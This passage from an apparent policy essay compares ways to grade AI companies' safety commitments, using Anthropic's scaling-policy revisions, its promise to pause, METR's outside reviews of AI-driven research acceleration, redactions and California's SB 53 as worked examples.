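- Version 3.2 strengthened oversight. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, gained the power to request outside reviews of these reports and approve the reviewers.
- Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but let fewer employees see the full one.

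Version 3.0 is clearly weaker than version 2.2 on the promise to pause, but it is stronger on public reporting. A single label for the whole document would hide one of these changes, so the rater should grade each promise separately.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also miss a slow decline. If eight successive revisions each weakened a framework by 5%, no single change would look serious, but together they would remove about a third of its strength. The rater therefore also needs to compare each version with the original.

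Changes to definitions can matter as much as changes to promises. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that AI must raise the overall pace of progress, not just prevent a slowdown, to cross its research threshold. Suppose progress would have fallen from 10 units a year to 5, but AI tools keep it at 10. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, which this case may not lead to. This is reasonable, but the change still narrows the trigger for a pause.

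Some changes don't clearly strengthen or weaken a commitment. Anthropic replaced lists of required controls for future models with a requirement for strong arguments that the models are safe. It considers the lists too rigid, and a good argument could be more protective than a bad list. But outsiders can more easily check whether a company installed a particular control than whether its argument is strong. The fairest label for this change is probably "more flexible and harder to check".

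This technique can also penalize openness, because a company that publishes every edit gives critics more to quote than one that quietly replaces a web page. Raters should archive every company's framework themselves and mark down any company that doesn't publish its changes. California's SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish material changes to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification.

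Anthropic's safety roadmap, a separate list of goals, is a good model for recording such changes. In February 2026 the company set a goal to build, by January 2027, an internal system at least as good as its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons. It met the goal in October and kept the original wording next to the result in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, so readers can see that it didn't lower the goal first.

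### Outside validation that expires

SBTi checks a company's climate target before approving it, and the company must later renew it. For AI, an outside body could check a company's claim that its safeguards are adequate, or that a model is below a threshold, and the approval would expire after a set time or a specified event. Such checks matter more for a promise to pause than for most other commitments, because otherwise the company decides for itself whether the conditions for a pause have been met.

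The best example so far is METR's 11-week study, between August and October 2026, of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff examined employee surveys and data on staffing, computing power and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. That is a weaker financial tie than SBTi has with its customers, but METR still depends on companies for access.

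METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The result is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

The work also let METR check Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

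In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A rater relying on the public report could not have learned this.

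Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. METR may have influenced that declaration, but Anthropic had already told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had also concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the project and didn't see the unredacted report.

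The public still can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the public version omits most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a serious reason here. METR negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can tell how much they have to take on METR's word.

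*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the rest of the evidence. A government body could probably examine that evidence without publishing it, much as tax authorities examine company accounts.

An outside reviewer can disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample. Unlike SBTi's dashboard, which mostly shows targets that passed, METR's published disagreements show readers which arguments failed.

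These reviews covered Anthropic's assessment of risk but didn't test whether the company would pause if its safeguards fell short. A rater could reasonably mark the trigger as partly validated and the promise to pause as not validated.

Even that result would soon be out of date, so SBTi's five-year cycle would be far too slow. METR's review of the July models came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covered, and Anthropic published its document on Claude Mythos 5.2 four days later. If progress has doubled in speed, as much now changes in 113 days as used to change in about seven and a half months.

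A fixed date isn't enough either, because a large advance can arrive the day after a review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined a more flexible approach. Anthropic argued that its conclusions also applied to future models, but only within a specified scope. A rater could let an approval lapse at whichever of these comes first:

- six months pass
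- the company starts using a model outside the approved scope, even internally
- the company weakens the safeguards or changes the threshold

Frequent expiry creates work for the few groups able to do these reviews, and companies might choose the friendliest reviewer. Anthropic's policy makes such favoritism less likely by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But it requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is significantly redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The company's leaders largely judge whether a model is highly capable and whether redactions are significant.

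Anthropic has since given METR and other evaluators "employee-like access". If this continues, the evaluators could watch for safeguard failures as they happen, including those that don't lead to a pause.

### Six results for one promise

The table applies the six techniques to Anthropic's promise. The grades are illustrative, and another rater could defend different ones.

| Technique | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Main weakness |
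|---|---|---|---|
| Design checklist | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Ignores how often the promise applies |
| Weakest reading | Partial | Weak | Can empty almost any promise |
| Unconditional promise | Partial | None | Overlooks useful cooperation |
| Conditional promise | Strong | Partial | Outsiders can't check the conditions |
| Promise and practice | Promise partial, practice untested | Promise weak, practice partial, overall weak | Outsiders see only disclosed pauses |
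| Comparison with the previous version | Slightly weaker | Weaker on pausing since version 2.2, stronger on reporting | Some changes have no clear direction |
| Outside validation | None for the pause | Trigger partly validated, pause not validated | Redactions, and results that date quickly |

An average of these grades would mean very little, because the new policy scores higher on the checklist and the old one scores higher on most of the other techniques. If a rater can use only one technique, grading conditional and unconditional promises separately probably gives the most information about a pause. Outside validation gives better evidence of whether the conditions for a pause have arisen, but it requires the company's cooperation.

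### Does marking down revisions discourage learning?

Companies may object that AI changes too quickly for fixed promises. Anthropic wrote its first policy before anyone knew which tests would work, and a company that fears a lower grade might keep a bad rule.

The objection is partly right. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests in 2024 because frequent deadlines had forced its teams to rush. Fewer, better tests may well be safer. A rater who automatically called the longer interval a retreat would encourage poor testing.

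But learning that a rule doesn't reduce risk is different from learning that it is expensive. A rater can ask the company to show what new evidence led to a change and why the new rule protects people at least as well. If the company can show both, the rater shouldn't deduct marks for the change. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its roadmap, where it aims to avoid weakening goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them".

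The change to the pause promise would still lose marks by this test, because Anthropic mainly argued from what its competitors might do, not from new evidence that pausing fails to make a model safer. Its reasoning may be sound, and the world may even be safer with Anthropic at the frontier. A lower grade would mean that readers can now count on less from the promise, whether or not Anthropic is right.

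The timing of a policy change also matters. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed an important threshold for AI research, but warned that it was becoming hard to rule this out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later. A critic could conclude that the company loosened its rules just as they were about to become burdensome, while a defender could reply that the old threshold had become too subjective to use. A rater can't determine the company's motives, but can ask companies to announce changes several months before they take effect, so that fewer revisions arrive just as the old rule would have applied.

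### Does grading firm wording produce vaguer promises?

A firm promise is easier to break than a vague one. If raters and journalists punish broken promises, companies may use vaguer words such as "aim" and "consider", and may also publish fewer promises.

Suppose a rater gives 100 points for a firm promise that the company keeps, 25 for a vague one and none for a broken or missing one. A company that cares only about its expected score should make the firm promise if it has more than a 25% chance of keeping it. If breaking the promise also brings legal trouble that the company considers as bad as losing 50 points, it needs more than a 50% chance. The scoring still favours firm promises over vague ones, but fewer companies will risk making a firm one.

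California's SB 53 adds such a legal risk, because it penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is only a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company. A public finding that the company broke the law could do more damage. Whether they worry more about the fine or the finding, its lawyers will probably want softer wording in the framework.

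Companies can also divide their promises between documents. Anthropic addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy for the measures it considers most important. This may be sensible because the two texts define catastrophic risk differently. But a company could put its impressive promises in a voluntary policy and only cautious ones in the document a regulator enforces. A rater who read only the voluntary policy would then overestimate what the company can be legally required to do.

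Raters can reduce the incentive to be vague by never scoring a missing promise above a broken one. They could also give extra credit for a promise in a legally enforceable document, since the possibility of a fine makes a firm promise more credible but also discourages companies from making one. This credit should be modest, because SB 53 allows a company to amend its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. A company that expects to break its promise to pause may be able to rewrite it first.

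Companies may try other ways to raise their scores, such as splitting one easy promise into five, attaching a condition that will never be met, or weakening a framework just after the rating comes out. Raters could counter these by grading promises by subject, checking whether each condition is realistic, and updating a grade whenever the framework changes. They shouldn't publish every detail of the scoring in advance if companies start tailoring their promises to it, though secrecy would make the grades harder to challenge. No scoring rule can remove the incentive to promise less when keeping a promise is expensive, and a company that expects a costly pause may accept a bad grade because it is cheaper.
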